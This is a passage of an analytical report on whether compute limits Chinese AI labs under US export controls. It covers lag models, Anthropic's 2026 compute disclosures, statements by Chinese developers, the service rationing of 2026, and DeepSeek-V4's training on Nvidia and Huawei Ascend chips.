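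It also complicates Ho and colleagues' figure. When the best labs move to larger runs, part of what looks like better software may be older software that works better at that scale. Efficiency at a lab limited to smaller runs would then improve less than sixfold a year. But V3's run of 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, well below GPT-4o's estimated total, was large enough to benefit a lot from a mixture-of-experts design.

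### Finding new methods takes compute

So far the model has treated progress in methods as if it came from nowhere. In reality, researchers have ideas, write code and run experiments, and most ideas fail. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt to represent this:

rate of software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

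The exponents are a guess, and Tadepalli says his main conclusion doesn't depend on them. But they give a rough idea of how much a compute shortage would slow research. With the same researchers and a tenth of the research compute, a lab would make progress 35 percent as fast. To make up the difference with people alone, it would need 6.6 times as much research labor.

If such a lab could learn nothing from anyone else, its methods would improve only 1.9-fold in the time its rival's improved sixfold, which is one year. If it started with a tenfold gap and chips grew equally on both sides, its lag would increase by between 4 and 8 months every year. Complete isolation is unrealistic, since Chinese labs read the same papers as everyone else, but the calculation shows how much a follower depends on published or leaked methods. If American labs became much better at keeping secrets, the same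 chip controls would have a larger effect.

### Anthropic's figures for 2026

In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed evidence that both sides can use. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, was responding to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist about how labs might slow their own progress. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he wrote that better algorithms had been the main source of capability growth in recent years, as 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train.

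"Most" allows for exceptions, and a commenter on backslashN (2026), a post in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that Anthropic's largest models could still have used more. According to the original post, the figure includes both pretraining and reinforcement learning.

A training run of 10^26 FLOP is about 30 times the size of V3's pretraining. At the speed DeepSeek got from its H800s, it would take 82 million GPU-hours, which is more than four and a half years on 2,048 chips or 34 days on 100,000. By SemiAnalysis's disputed count, DeepSeek's Hopper chips are equivalent in arithmetic to 24,500 H100s, enough to finish the run in under five months. Most models of this size therefore don't meet Heim and Huang's condition of needing 100,000 chips for training, unless their developer is in a hurry. A large Chinese company could manage such a run, which is good evidence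 for the critics because it means that limits on chips are a poor way to prevent that company from training one frontier model.

Kaplan even thought a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 FLOP in a single training run. He also called compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because labs need so much of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

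Spending at Anthropic fits that description. At DeepSeek's $2 per GPU-hour, a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $163 million. You reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, so one such run would be less than 2 percent of the total. Much of the rest goes to serving customers, but a large amount is clearly left for research. Amodei predicted in 2025 that companies would put their savings into models costing billions. Anthropic did go on to spend billions, but if he meant single training runs, most of its 2026 models cost far less than he expected.

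Anthropic's disclosure also affects the inputs to the lag model. Ho and colleagues needed figures for training compute to separate its effect from that of software. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders generally overestimate how much compute Claude models take. Anyone who overestimates it credits chips with improvements that came from better methods, so the true rate for software may be above sixfold. If final runs are also no longer growing fourfold a year, g is closer to 6 than to 24, and a given compute gap means a longer lag in months. But the relevant gap may be smaller, because when the leader trains with less compute than it has, a follower can match the run by using a larger share of its own chips.

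A Chinese lab would find it harder to match the research behind the run. McCandlish said that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than other developers, but admitted that it can't see their data. If he is right, good methods don't spread quickly even among American companies with plenty of chips, and a Chinese lab would have to develop its own with a smaller budget for experiments.

McCandlish also expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research on algorithms. In the lag model, faster progress shortens the lag. In Greenblatt's formula, handing research to AI also makes progress depend more on compute, because AI researchers run on chips. If AI did all the research labor, a lab with a tenth of the compute would also have a tenth of the labor, and would progress 10 percent as fast as its rival instead of 35 percent. The chip controls would then matter more for discovering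 new methods than for training any particular model, at least as long as the leading labs could keep those methods to themselves.

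## Chinese labs on computing power as their limit, 2024 to 2026

Liang Wenfeng, the DeepSeek founder whom Heim and Huang cited, has said more than once that computing power limits the company, and developers at several other Chinese companies agree with him. But they have also named other obstacles, and some had reasons to play up the chip shortage.

### Liang Wenfeng in July 2024

In July 2024, five months before V3, Liang told a publication of the Chinese media company 36Kr that DeepSeek had no short-term plans to raise money. He said its problem was "bans on shipments of advanced chips" and had never been money. The newsletter ChinaTalk translated the interview as *Deepseek: The Quiet Giant Leading China’s AI Race*.

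Liang also thought Chinese labs used their chips less efficiently. He estimated that the best of them needed four times as much compute as the best foreign labs, with one doubling due to worse model designs and training methods and the other to getting less out of their data. Epoch AI's later guess for DeepSeek corresponds to a factor of only about 2.4, but Liang was describing Chinese labs in general, before V3, so the two don't necessarily conflict.

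When the conversation turned to innovation, he said China lacked confidence and the knowledge of how to organize talented people, but certainly not capital. So he named chips as the problem for DeepSeek, which had money and considered its organization a strength, but not as the main problem for the whole Chinese industry.

### DeepSeek-V3.2 and missing knowledge

In *DeepSeek-V3.2*, a December 2025 paper on a successor to V3, DeepSeek's engineers wrote that the gap between closed and open models seemed to be widening. They wrote that "fewer total training FLOPs" had left V3.2 with narrower world knowledge than the leading closed models, and that they planned to fix this with more pretraining compute.

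Their test results fit that explanation fairly well. The table gives scores, with the average output length in thousands of tokens in brackets.

| Test | V3.2 | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025), percent | 93.1 (16) | 94.6 (13) | 95.0 (15) |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond), percent | 82.4 (7) | 85.7 (8) | 91.9 (8) |
| Expert questions from many fields (Humanity's Last Exam), percent | 25.1 (21) | 26.3 (15) | 37.7 (15) |
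| Competitive programming (Codeforces), rating | 2386 (42) | 2537 (29) | 2708 (22) |

V3.2 scored within two points of Google's Gemini in mathematics, which mostly requires reasoning, but almost 13 points lower on the expert questions, which also require a lot of specialist knowledge.

V3.2 also tended to need more tokens than Gemini to reach an answer of similar quality. An experimental variant, V3.2-Speciale, almost matched Gemini's programming rating, but used 77,000 tokens per problem to Gemini's 22,000. The extra tokens take up computing power every time someone asks a question, which is a burden for a lab with few chips. DeepSeek limited the length of the standard V3.2's answers to save money, and accepted somewhat lower scores.

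DeepSeek's engineers criticized open-model developers for spending too little compute on post-training. R1's training had taken about 5.5 percent as much compute as V3's pretraining, and for V3.2 they raised post-training to more than 10 percent of pretraining compute. Ten percent of V3's pretraining compute is 266,000 GPU-hours, which a cluster the size of V3's could supply in under six days. A chip shortage can hardly have stopped DeepSeek from doing this earlier. More likely, it first had to find methods that kept long reinforcement learning stable and build enough training tasks. The V3.2 paper describes several such methods and more than 1,800 artificial environments where the model practised using software tools.

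Geopolitechs' *What DeepSeek V3.2 Really Tells Us* treats DeepSeek's paper on the model as proof that compute decides who leads in AI. DeepSeek's engineers did attribute V3.2's limited breadth of knowledge to a lack of compute, but they attributed its other weaknesses at least partly to its training methods.

### The AGI-Next summit of January 2026

On 10 January 2026, Tsinghua University and Zhipu AI (known abroad as Z.ai) held the AGI-Next conference in Beijing. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) contains a translated transcript. The moderator, Li Guangmi, asked a panel how likely it was that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese in three to five years.

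Justin Lin (Lin Junyang), the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, answered 20 percent and called that "already very optimistic". Business Today's *‘Stretched thin’* (2026), which relied on Bloomberg, gave his estimate as under 20 percent and applied it only to overtaking American companies through fundamental breakthroughs. eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026) attributed the estimate to researchers from several companies. In the transcript, only Lin gives a number, and Tencent's Yao Shunyu calls the probability "quite high".

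Lin said that total American compute might be 10 to 100 times China's. IFP's projection of a 31-fold gap under a full export ban is within that range.

He was just as concerned about how each side used its chips. He said OpenAI and others put a huge amount of compute into research on the next generation of models, while at Alibaba "fulfilling delivery requirements" for customers used up the vast majority of compute. This makes the gap in research compute wider than the overall gap. If an American lab has ten times as much compute as a Chinese one and keeps 30 percent of it for research, while the Chinese lab keeps only 10 percent, the American lab has 30 times as much research compute. By Greenblatt's formula, the Chinese lab's methods would then improve 22 percent as fast as the American lab's, given equally good researchers, compared with 35 percent if both labs kept the same share for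 research.

Lin had seen this on a small scale when Qwen's team once tested its ideas on a model with 1.8 billion parameters because it didn't have the computing power to run every experiment on one with 7 billion. But he also saw advantages in having few chips. He said the shortage forces labs to design their algorithms and infrastructure together, while labs with plenty of chips waste them on models that turn out to be useless. He regretted missing a chance to extend this joint design to the chips themselves. In 2021 Alibaba's chip designers asked him what AI models would look like in three years, the time they needed to bring out a chip, and he couldn't tell them.

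Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder and chief scientist, warned that the gap with the United States "might still be widening". According to eWeek, citing the South China Morning Post, his reason was that American companies had many unreleased models, whose quality outsiders can't check. This makes more sense than ChinaTalk's translation, in which the reason is that American models are mostly closed, since anyone can pay to test a closed model. Tang didn't mention chips here. He later spoke of a gap in research at corporate labs, and hoped the government could help free people like Lin from delivery work.

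Yao, a former OpenAI researcher who had become Tencent's chief AI scientist, was the most optimistic of the three. He said compute might "ultimately" become the bottleneck. China already had plenty of electricity, but in that case it would need better lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon, and better software for its own chips. He also cited Chinese businesses' reluctance to pay for software as an obstacle. The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now* correctly reports lithography as his main technical hurdle, but Yao considered attitudes more important. He said Chinese researchers could reproduce a proven method within months and with few chips, but too few of them would take a risk on an unproven one.

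### Warnings in the spring of 2026

Developers from more companies soon warned of limited computing power too. Trivium China's *China's AI leaders warn of compute crunch* (2026) covers a panel at the Zhongguancun Forum in Beijing on 27 March with Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI, Zhang Peng of Zhipu, Luo Fuli, who leads Xiaomi's work on AI models, and Xia Lixue of Infinigence. Infinigence provides computing infrastructure, so Xia had a commercial interest in the subject.

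Nathan Lambert visited most of the leading Chinese labs that spring. In Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs*, he describes "desperation" for more Nvidia chips. He writes that everyone he met preferred them for training, was progressing more slowly without enough of them, and would obviously have bought more if they could. People spoke well of Huawei's chips for inference, and many labs had access to some.

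Another member of the group titled his account *A big lesson of my China visit: compute shortages are holding back Chinese AI*. He cites an estimate that OpenAI alone has about as much compute as the entire Chinese AI industry. A third traveller advised caution in Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs*, which says that their hosts were doing their best to make a favourable impression and that a Beijing newspaper used the visit to advertise Chinese innovation. Complaining about chip shortages doesn't undermine that impression, because a good model looks more impressive if its developers had few chips.

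### Liang's leaked remarks to investors

In minutes of a meeting with prospective investors, DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng attributes every difference between China and the US in talent, models and applications to computing resources. Zhang described the minutes for the Chinese outlet Yicai in *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*. OODA Loop's *DeepSeek’s Liang Wenfeng Breaks His Silence* dates the meeting to 20 May 2026. A transcript leaked in July, but neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed it when Zhang wrote.

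He says DeepSeek is 12 to 18 months behind the leading American companies and gets comparable results with about a twentieth of their compute. These numbers are consistent, since a twentyfold gap in effective compute means a lag of 11 to 20 months in the simple lag model of the previous section.

Liang puts DeepSeek's own compute at the equivalent of about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips, most of them delivered in the previous two months. By his account, then, DeepSeek had the equivalent of fewer than 10,000 before the spring of 2026. SemiAnalysis's estimate for January 2025 was equivalent to about 24,500 H100s. Either SemiAnalysis counted far too many, or Liang left out chips that High-Flyer used or that he preferred not to mention.

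Another claim in the minutes is hard to accept as it stands. Liang says the largest models have about 800 billion active parameters, and that DeepSeek couldn't afford to train one even if it spent all its new funding on compute. The funding came to about $7.4 billion. With as much text as V3, such a model would take

6 × 800 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 7.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

At V3's speed, the final training run would take 58 million GPU-hours, which would cost $116 million at a rent of $2 per GPU-hour. If that run were a tenth of the cost of developing the model, as at OpenAI, the total would be about $1.2 billion. Training on five times as much text would raise the total to $5.8 billion. So Liang's claim is plausible only on generous assumptions, or if he meant to include the cost of serving the model to users.

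### Reasons to exaggerate

Most of these speakers wanted something that a chip shortage would help to justify. Li ended the AGI-Next panel by calling for more capital and more compute for Chinese AI. Zhipu and MiniMax had just raised over $1 billion between them on the Hong Kong stock exchange. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes Chinese lobbying at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. Alibaba and Tencent wanted Washington to take them off its lists of restricted companies, and other Chinese contacts asked for access to the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. Several people argued that labs would do more safety testing if they had more compute. Predicting defeat also makes it easier for a company to exceed expectations.

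Liang's leaked remarks deserve more weight than a conference speech because he seems not to have meant them for the public. *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) reports that DeepSeek paused its next funding round after the leak, partly because the leak frustrated Liang. Bloomberg, which published the article, had not verified the transcript. According to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, Liang also told the investors that DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips", which he is unlikely to have said in public. But he was asking the investors for money, much of it for computing, so he still had a motive to stress the shortage.

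### The rationing of 2026

What the companies did to their own customers is better evidence. Caixin's *Computing Shortage Forces Chinese AI Firms to Ration Services* (2026) lists measures at nearly all of the large ones by 21 April:

| Company | What happened |
|---|---|
| Zhipu | Cut sales of its coding subscription to 20 percent of the earlier level in January, raised prices in February and March, gave subscribers refunds in April |
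| Alibaba | Suspended non-essential internal work over the Spring Festival to free chips for AI; stopped selling its basic coding package in April |
| ByteDance | Repeatedly restricted access to its chatbot Doubao; switched off a phone feature over the Spring Festival |
| Moonshot, MiniMax | Overloaded or suspended services for developers |
| Tencent, Baidu | Periodic quotas for heavy users of their clouds |
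| DeepSeek | An outage of almost 12 hours in late March |

Zhipu's actions are the strongest of these signs of a computing shortage. It turned away four fifths of its potential new business, although those customers could easily go to a competitor, and then refunded money to existing customers, which a company wouldn't do to impress regulators. Price increases and outages are weaker evidence, because any company may profit from raising prices when demand is high, and an outage can have many causes, including bad software.

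It's less clear that the export controls caused the shortage. Demand had grown sharply because of agents such as OpenClaw, which use tens or hundreds of times as many tokens per task as a chatbot. Weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many models, was seven to eight times what it had been a year earlier. Even a Chinese company whose compute grew fourfold a year, as Anthropic's spending did, would have fallen behind that demand.

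American companies were also short of capacity. In April, Anthropic stopped letting subscribers use Claude through outside tools like OpenClaw. Nvidia, AMD and Google all depend on TSMC for their most advanced chips, and TSMC's new factories for those chips will not start production until 2027 or 2028.

Chinese companies were already rationing AI services in June 2024. Kuaishou, a video platform, limited how many people could test its video generator, and Moonshot warned users that it might run out of capacity at busy times. Alibaba, Baidu and ByteDance made heavy corporate users wait, as Lim (2024) reported in *China’s AI companies are reportedly rationing the use of their services*. Companies outside China were also scrambling for Nvidia's chips at the time.

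A worldwide shortage would therefore probably have forced Chinese companies to ration computing power in 2026 even without export controls. The controls made the shortage worse in China by keeping those companies from bidding for the best chips and Chinese factories from buying the equipment to make equivalents. They could also prolong it, since new capacity at TSMC will help Chinese developers only if they can buy or rent the chips it produces.

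### A "managed condition"

Three months after the rationing, Alvin Wang Graylin came back from the Shanghai conference with a calmer view. In the Asia Society report he wrote with Triolo and others, he calls scarcity "a managed condition rather than a crisis." Labs still wanted better chips but had reorganized their work around the shortage. They trained their best models largely on Nvidia Blackwells rented through partners abroad. Their engineers also spent a lot of time adapting models to Chinese chips, which practitioners considered about two generations behind.

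This is evidence against predictions that the controls would cripple Chinese labs, but compute may still limit them, because a lab that copes with less compute than it wants could still accomplish more if it had more. Graylin concludes that the controls put labs at a measurable disadvantage, which their workarounds don't fully remove. He doubts that tightening the controls further would achieve much, because he thinks the labs' adaptations are now permanent.

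Data is a more serious rival explanation. Lambert learned that Chinese labs found outside data suppliers so poor that their researchers often built training environments themselves, while American labs reportedly spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year on such environments. Liang described a similar problem to his investors, saying that half of DeepSeek's core researchers were labelling data, according to the selected answers in Momentum Asia's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s fundraising meeting* (2026). In one answer he says that high-quality labelling is too expensive for DeepSeek, and in another that the bottleneck is time, not money or chips, and that Chinese labs should largely overcome it within a year. Both answers contradict his claim that compute explains everything. If Patel and Han are right that pretraining has improved mostly through better data, a lab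 with poor data would waste some of the capacity of any new chips it got.

Money matters more than it did in 2024. *Anthropic’s Mythos Spooked DeepSeek, Prompting Its $7.4 Billion Fundraising* (Yang, Liu and Osawa, 2026) reports that Liang funded DeepSeek entirely from his own wealth until the spring of 2026. In the minutes, Liang lists lower investment beside the chip restrictions as a Chinese disadvantage, and complains that too many Chinese companies are building the same kind of model. If China had a tenth of America's compute and split it evenly among ten companies, while three companies split America's, each Chinese company would have about a thirtieth of what each American one had. The export controls would account for only part of that gap.

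A lack of talent looks like the weakest alternative explanation. Lambert met many able students doing central work at the labs, and Liang expects any shortage of people to pass within a few years. Yao complained about a reluctance to take risks, which more chips might partly fix, because a researcher who can run only a few experiments has good reason to choose safe ones.

### Which use of compute is short?

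Compute is a binding constraint if, without more of it, more of anything else helps little. The case is strongest for inference. Zhipu and MiniMax raised their $1 billion in January, and by April neither could serve all its customers. More money, better researchers and better data would not have put more chips in their data centers that month. More efficient models would have helped, but both companies were already trying hard to make them. Chinese chips ease the shortage for inference more than they ease other compute shortages, since Epoch AI's best guess in *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* (2026) is that labs use them fairly often for inference but rarely to pretrain large models.

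The claim that computing power limits research is plausible but rests mostly on what people say. Lin's account is the most convincing because he explains how the limit arises, with customers' requests using chips that experiments need. At DeepSeek, researchers may spend half their time on projects they choose, as long as compute is available. Yet Liang also told investors that exploratory research needs "very few" chips and mainly takes ideas. That may be true of the first test of an idea, but not of the later experiments that show whether it works in a large model. Data and caution also slow research, so compute is probably one of several limits.

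The evidence that computing power limits Chinese labs is weakest for final training runs. Limited training compute did leave V3.2 with narrow knowledge, and the developers Lambert met wanted Nvidia chips for training above all. But at V3's training speed, DeepSeek could use its 20,000 chips to train Liang's model with 800 billion active parameters on as much text as V3 in about four months, though this would leave no chips for experiments or customers during that time.

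## DeepSeek-V4 and the turn to Huawei chips, 2025 to 2026

A Chinese lab that can't get enough Nvidia chips can try Chinese ones, and Huawei's Ascend processors are the leading candidates. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried and failed to train R2, the planned successor to its R1 model, on Ascend chips. According to The Decoder's summary of the story, *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*, Chinese regulators encouraged DeepSeek to switch from Nvidia to Ascend after R1 came out. DeepSeek then had persistent technical problems and couldn't complete a successful training run, even with Huawei engineers on site.

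According to *DeepSeek delays new AI model amid Huawei chip issues* (2025), DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Huawei's Ascend chips for inference. Problems with Huawei's chips were also the main reason R2 missed its planned May launch. The whole account comes from three unnamed people, but it fits DeepSeek's later releases, since its next models were V3.1 and V3.2 and its website lists no R2.

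### Why training is harder to move than inference

Some analysts said that Ascend chips had poor stability, slower links between chips than Nvidia's systems, and worse software (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Ritwik Gupta, who co-wrote *Whack-a-Chip*, was the one who criticized the software. All three weaknesses do more harm in training than in inference.

Chip stability matters more in training than in inference. When a chip fails during inference, some users have to wait or ask again. In training, thousands of chips work on one model in step, so one failure can stop them all until engineers restart the run from a saved copy. If a run uses 10,000 chips and each fails once every five years on average, the run stops every four or five hours. With chips that fail five times as often, it stops about every 50 minutes and may make little progress between restarts.

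The links between chips matter more in training than in running a finished model because more chips have to exchange data. Each copy of a finished model runs on one group of chips, and the copies don't have to communicate. During training, every chip has to combine its adjustments to the parameters with those from the rest of the cluster, thousands of times.

Software for training is harder to move to a new chip than software for inference because training includes a backward pass, for which engineers have to write and tune a second set of programs. Mistakes in training are also harder to catch early. An inference program should give the same answers on an Ascend as on an Nvidia chip, which takes minutes to check, but a small numerical error in training may only show up weeks later as a worse model.

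### V4's size and training compute

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 on 24 April 2026, sixteen months after V3. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two mixture-of-experts models. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active for each token, and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. The cheaper V4-Flash has 284 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active, and was trained on 32 trillion tokens.

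By the usual formula, pretraining V4-Pro took

6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP,

about three times as much as V3. Most of the increase came from using more than twice as much text. Growth of threefold in sixteen months is about 2.2-fold a year, well below the fourfold annual growth in Anthropic's compute spending. V4-Pro's pretraining is also only a tenth of the 10^26 FLOP that Kaplan gave as a ceiling for most of Anthropic's 2026 models.

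The V4-Pro training run would take 7.9 million GPU-hours at the speed DeepSeek got from its H800s, which would cost about $16 million at $2 an hour. A cluster of 10,000 H800s could finish in 33 days. According to Liang, DeepSeek had the equivalent of slightly fewer than 10,000 before the spring of 2026, so it could have trained V4-Pro, but the run would have occupied most of its chips for a month or more.

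In the V3.2 paper, DeepSeek's engineers blamed a shortage of training compute for that model's narrow knowledge and promised to fix it. V4 is a fairly good test of their explanation. The table compares the base models, before any tuning of their answers, with scores in percentages.

| | V3.2 | V4-Flash | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active parameters (billions) | 37 | 13 | 49 |
| Total parameters (billions) | 671 | 284 | 1,600 |
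| Pretraining compute (10^24 FLOP) | At least 3.3 | 2.5 | 9.7 |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA Verified) | 28.3 | 30.1 | 55.2 |
| Recall of facts (FACTS Parametric) | 27.1 | 33.9 | 62.6 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 60.5 | 57.4 | 64.5 |
| Programming (BigCodeBench) | 63.9 | 56.8 | 59.2 |

V4-Pro scored about twice as high as V3.2 on the two tests of factual knowledge, but only slightly higher in mathematics and lower on one programming test. Flash was trained on nearly the same text as Pro and used most of the same new methods, yet its factual scores were close to V3.2's. So the improvement in knowledge came mainly from a bigger model and more compute rather than from better methods.

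Flash is the better evidence for efficiency. It beat V3.2 on 17 of the 24 tests in the paper, with about three quarters of the compute that V3 had needed. That is a real gain, but smaller than Ho and colleagues' rate of sixfold a year would suggest. At that rate, Flash should have been able to match V3 with less than a tenth of its compute. The comparison understates progress, because Flash somewhat outperformed V3.2 and because comparing base models leaves out improvements in post-training.

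### Handling a million tokens

V4 accepts up to a million tokens at once, enough for a large codebase or a long record of an agent's work. In ordinary attention, the model compares each new token with every earlier one, so the arithmetic and the key-value cache (the store of intermediate results) grow with the length of the text.

V4 alternates between two kinds of layer that compress this store:

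- In compressed sparse attention, the model merges the results for every 4 tokens into one entry. A quick, low-precision search then scores the entries, and the model reads only the best 1,024 in full.
- In heavily compressed attention, the model merges every 128 tokens into one entry and reads all the entries.

Both kinds of layer also keep the latest 128 tokens uncompressed, since recent words tend to matter most. At a million tokens, an ordinary layer would read a million entries. A layer of the first kind searches 250,000 entries and reads 1,024 of them, and a layer of the second kind reads about 7,800.

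DeepSeek's engineers calculate that V4-Pro needs 27 percent as much arithmetic per token as V3.2 at this length, and 10 percent as much memory for the cache. V3.2 was already hard to beat because it read selectively. Most of the memory saving comes from the merging. V4-Pro's cache has about one entry for every eight tokens, averaged over its layers, while V3.2's had one for every token. At V3's 70 kilobytes per token, a conversation of a million tokens would take up 70 gigabytes, nearly all of an H800's memory. A cache a tenth that size would leave room for several more users.

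The 27 percent figure applies only to very long texts. For a short question, attention takes little compute, and V4-Pro needs about a third more compute overall than V3.2 because it has more active parameters. DeepSeek also converted all operations into 8-bit equivalents, so part of the reduction comes from using shorter numbers.

### How fast do the links need to be?

DeepSeek's engineers also worked out how much interconnect bandwidth a chip needs for a model like V4. As with V3, the chips send tokens to experts on other chips while they calculate. The transfers cost no extra time as long as the experts' arithmetic takes at least as long, which is the case when

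C / B ≤ arithmetic per token and expert / bytes sent per token and expert,

where C is the chip's speed in operations per second and B is the bandwidth of its links in bytes per second.

In V4-Pro, a token is a list of 7,168 numbers. Each expert multiplies it by three matrices of 7,168 by 3,072 numbers, which takes 6 × 7,168 × 3,072, or 132 million, operations. The token travels to the expert in 8-bit numbers and the result returns in 16-bit numbers, so the links carry three bytes for each of the 7,168 numbers, or 21,504 bytes. Dividing the operations by the bytes gives 6,144. Each gigabyte per second of bandwidth can therefore hide the communication for 6.1 trillion operations per second, and any bandwidth beyond that brings little benefit. (Flash has narrower experts, and the ratio is only 4.1 trillion.)

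This suits chips with slow links because a slow link does no harm if it can keep up with the chip's arithmetic. By this condition, an H800 with 200 gigabytes per second in each direction can hide the communication for about 1,200 trillion operations per second, which is more than its 16-bit peak but less than its 8-bit peak. A chip just under the 2022 rule's limit of 600 gigabytes per second, or 300 each way, could do so for about 1,800 trillion, over 90 percent of the H100's 8-bit peak. With such a design, the 2022 limit would hardly slow the traffic between experts.

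To come close to this in practice, the engineers divide the experts into small groups, or waves. While a chip calculates for one wave, it receives the tokens for the next and sends back the results of the previous one. They report that this makes ordinary inference 1.50 to 1.73 times as fast as strong existing software, and some tasks, such as generating attempts for reinforcement learning, up to 1.96 times as fast. V4 also drops V3's rule that limited each token to experts on at most four nodes.

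The condition covers only the traffic between tokens and experts. Training involves a lot of other communication, which turned out to matter more on Huawei's hardware.

### Which chips trained V4

DeepSeek's engineers write that they validated the scheme of waves on both Nvidia and Ascend chips. The speed-ups they report are for inference and for generating attempts, and the software they published for the scheme is the Nvidia version. Their account of pretraining lists the number of tokens, the batch sizes and the learning rates, but not the chips, so it does not confirm some readers' inference that Ascend chips trained V4.

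One technical detail, though, hints that DeepSeek trained V4 at least partly on Nvidia chips. To make training repeatable, its engineers changed how the backward pass adds up results from each "SM", Nvidia's name for the processor units in its chips. They would have had little reason to do this if they had trained V4 entirely on Ascends. The numerical traces that DePue's team found in V4-Flash also point to Nvidia chips, specifically Blackwells.

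Huawei claimed a smaller role in training V4 than many headlines suggested. According to The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*, which cites Reuters, Huawei said its chips were used for part of the training of V4's Flash version, and DeepSeek did not say whether it had also used Nvidia chips. A chart in an April 2026 report by the Chinese broker Soochow Securities also says Huawei's Ascend chips were used for part of Flash's training, and describes the Pro version as still being adapted for training on Chinese chips. Fortune (2026) went further, reporting that DeepSeek said it had used Ascend processors to train its new model, but did not distinguish between the two versions.

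Huawei's claim and the Blackwell traces could both be true. The traces date from the start of pretraining, so DeepSeek could have begun Flash on Blackwells and used Ascends for a later stage, such as post-training. Even if Huawei's chips had pretrained all of Flash, they would have supplied only about a fifth of the pretraining compute for the two V4 models.

| Task | Chips | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
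| Pretraining V4-Pro | Probably Nvidia | DeepSeek has not named them; indirect signs in its paper |
| Starting V4-Flash's pretraining | Probably Nvidia Blackwell | Traces in the published model |
| Part of V4-Flash's training | Huawei Ascend | Huawei's statement |
| Further training of V4-Pro by an outside institute | Huawei Ascend 910C | Detailed technical report |
| Answering users | Huawei Ascend 950, among others | Statements by both companies and published software |

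Other Chinese labs use domestic chips in much the same way. Writing for Epoch AI, Wu, Denain and Ho (2026) guess in *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* that these labs rarely pretrain large models on domestic chips. They say the labs do use these chips to post-train large models and to train small ones. Z.ai, for example, trained its image generator GLM-Image entirely on Chinese chips, but the model has 16 billion parameters, probably 10 to 100 times fewer than the company's largest. ByteDance advertised for engineers who know Nvidia's software and for others with experience of Ascend and Cambricon, another Chinese make. Job advertisements show what skills a company wants, not how many chips of each kind it has, so they are weaker evidence than a chip count.

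### Post-training V4-Pro on the Ascend 910C

The most detailed public account of training a large model on Huawei chips comes from the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute in southern China. In *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), published in July, its engineers describe how they further trained all 1.6 trillion parameters of V4-Pro on Ascend 910C chips, the generation before the 950. They wanted to improve the model at operations research, the mathematics of problems such as scheduling and transport. Its average score on four tests in that field rose from 70.2 to 77.3 percent.

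With publicly available software, the Huawei chips ran at 11.67 percent of their peak. The engineers changed how they divided the model, moved some work to ordinary processors, and rewrote the slowest programs with the help of an AI agent. Utilization rose to 34.22 percent, so the same work took about a third of the time. The Nvidia H800s that trained V3 averaged 35 percent. Huawei's chips can therefore run about as close to their peak as Nvidia's, at least after a lot of skilled work on one model.

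The engineers also measured where the time went before their improvements. Communication took 52.2 percent of it:

| Type of communication | Share of communication time (percent) |
|---|---|
| Combining partial results and adjustments to the parameters | 48.4 |
| Passing data from one stage of the model to the next | 36.7 |
| Sending tokens to experts and back | 14.5 |
| Other | 0.4 |

Traffic to experts, which DeepSeek's balance condition covers, was the smallest of the three main types. The engineers credit the fast links in Huawei's "supernode", 384 chips wired together to work like one large machine. So slow links are not a general weakness of Ascend hardware, although analysts had said they were. The bigger problem was that training creates so many other kinds of traffic, and the standard software did not overlap them well with calculation.

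V4's compressed attention also ran inefficiently on the 910C. During ordinary matrix multiplication, the chip's matrix units were busy over 90 percent of the time. But when attention searched for and fetched scattered entries from memory, the arithmetic units it relied on were mostly idle. Attention took about a quarter of the computation time, more than all the ordinary matrix multiplication combined. A method that reduces arithmetic may save much less time on a chip that is slow at irregular memory access, unless someone rewrites the software for that chip.

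Post-training on Ascends was a much easier test than pretraining. The institute started from a finished model and used about 10,000 examples for the last stage of training. Pretraining V4-Pro meant processing 33 trillion tokens, and DeepSeek struggled to keep the process stable. Its engineers report sudden jumps in the training loss, which recurred after they returned to an earlier version of the model. They controlled the jumps with two techniques that they say they don't fully understand. On unfamiliar chips, engineers also have to find out whether the model, the software or the hardware caused such a jump. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, treats post-training on Ascends as a major step but reports that Chinese chipmakers still struggle with training as a whole.

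### V4's price and the supply of chips

Huawei's chips were ready to run V4 for users from the day of its release. Baptista reported for Reuters that DeepSeek had given Huawei early access to the model and had not shown it to American chipmakers for tuning. Huawei said within hours of the release that its Ascend 950 chips fully supported V4.

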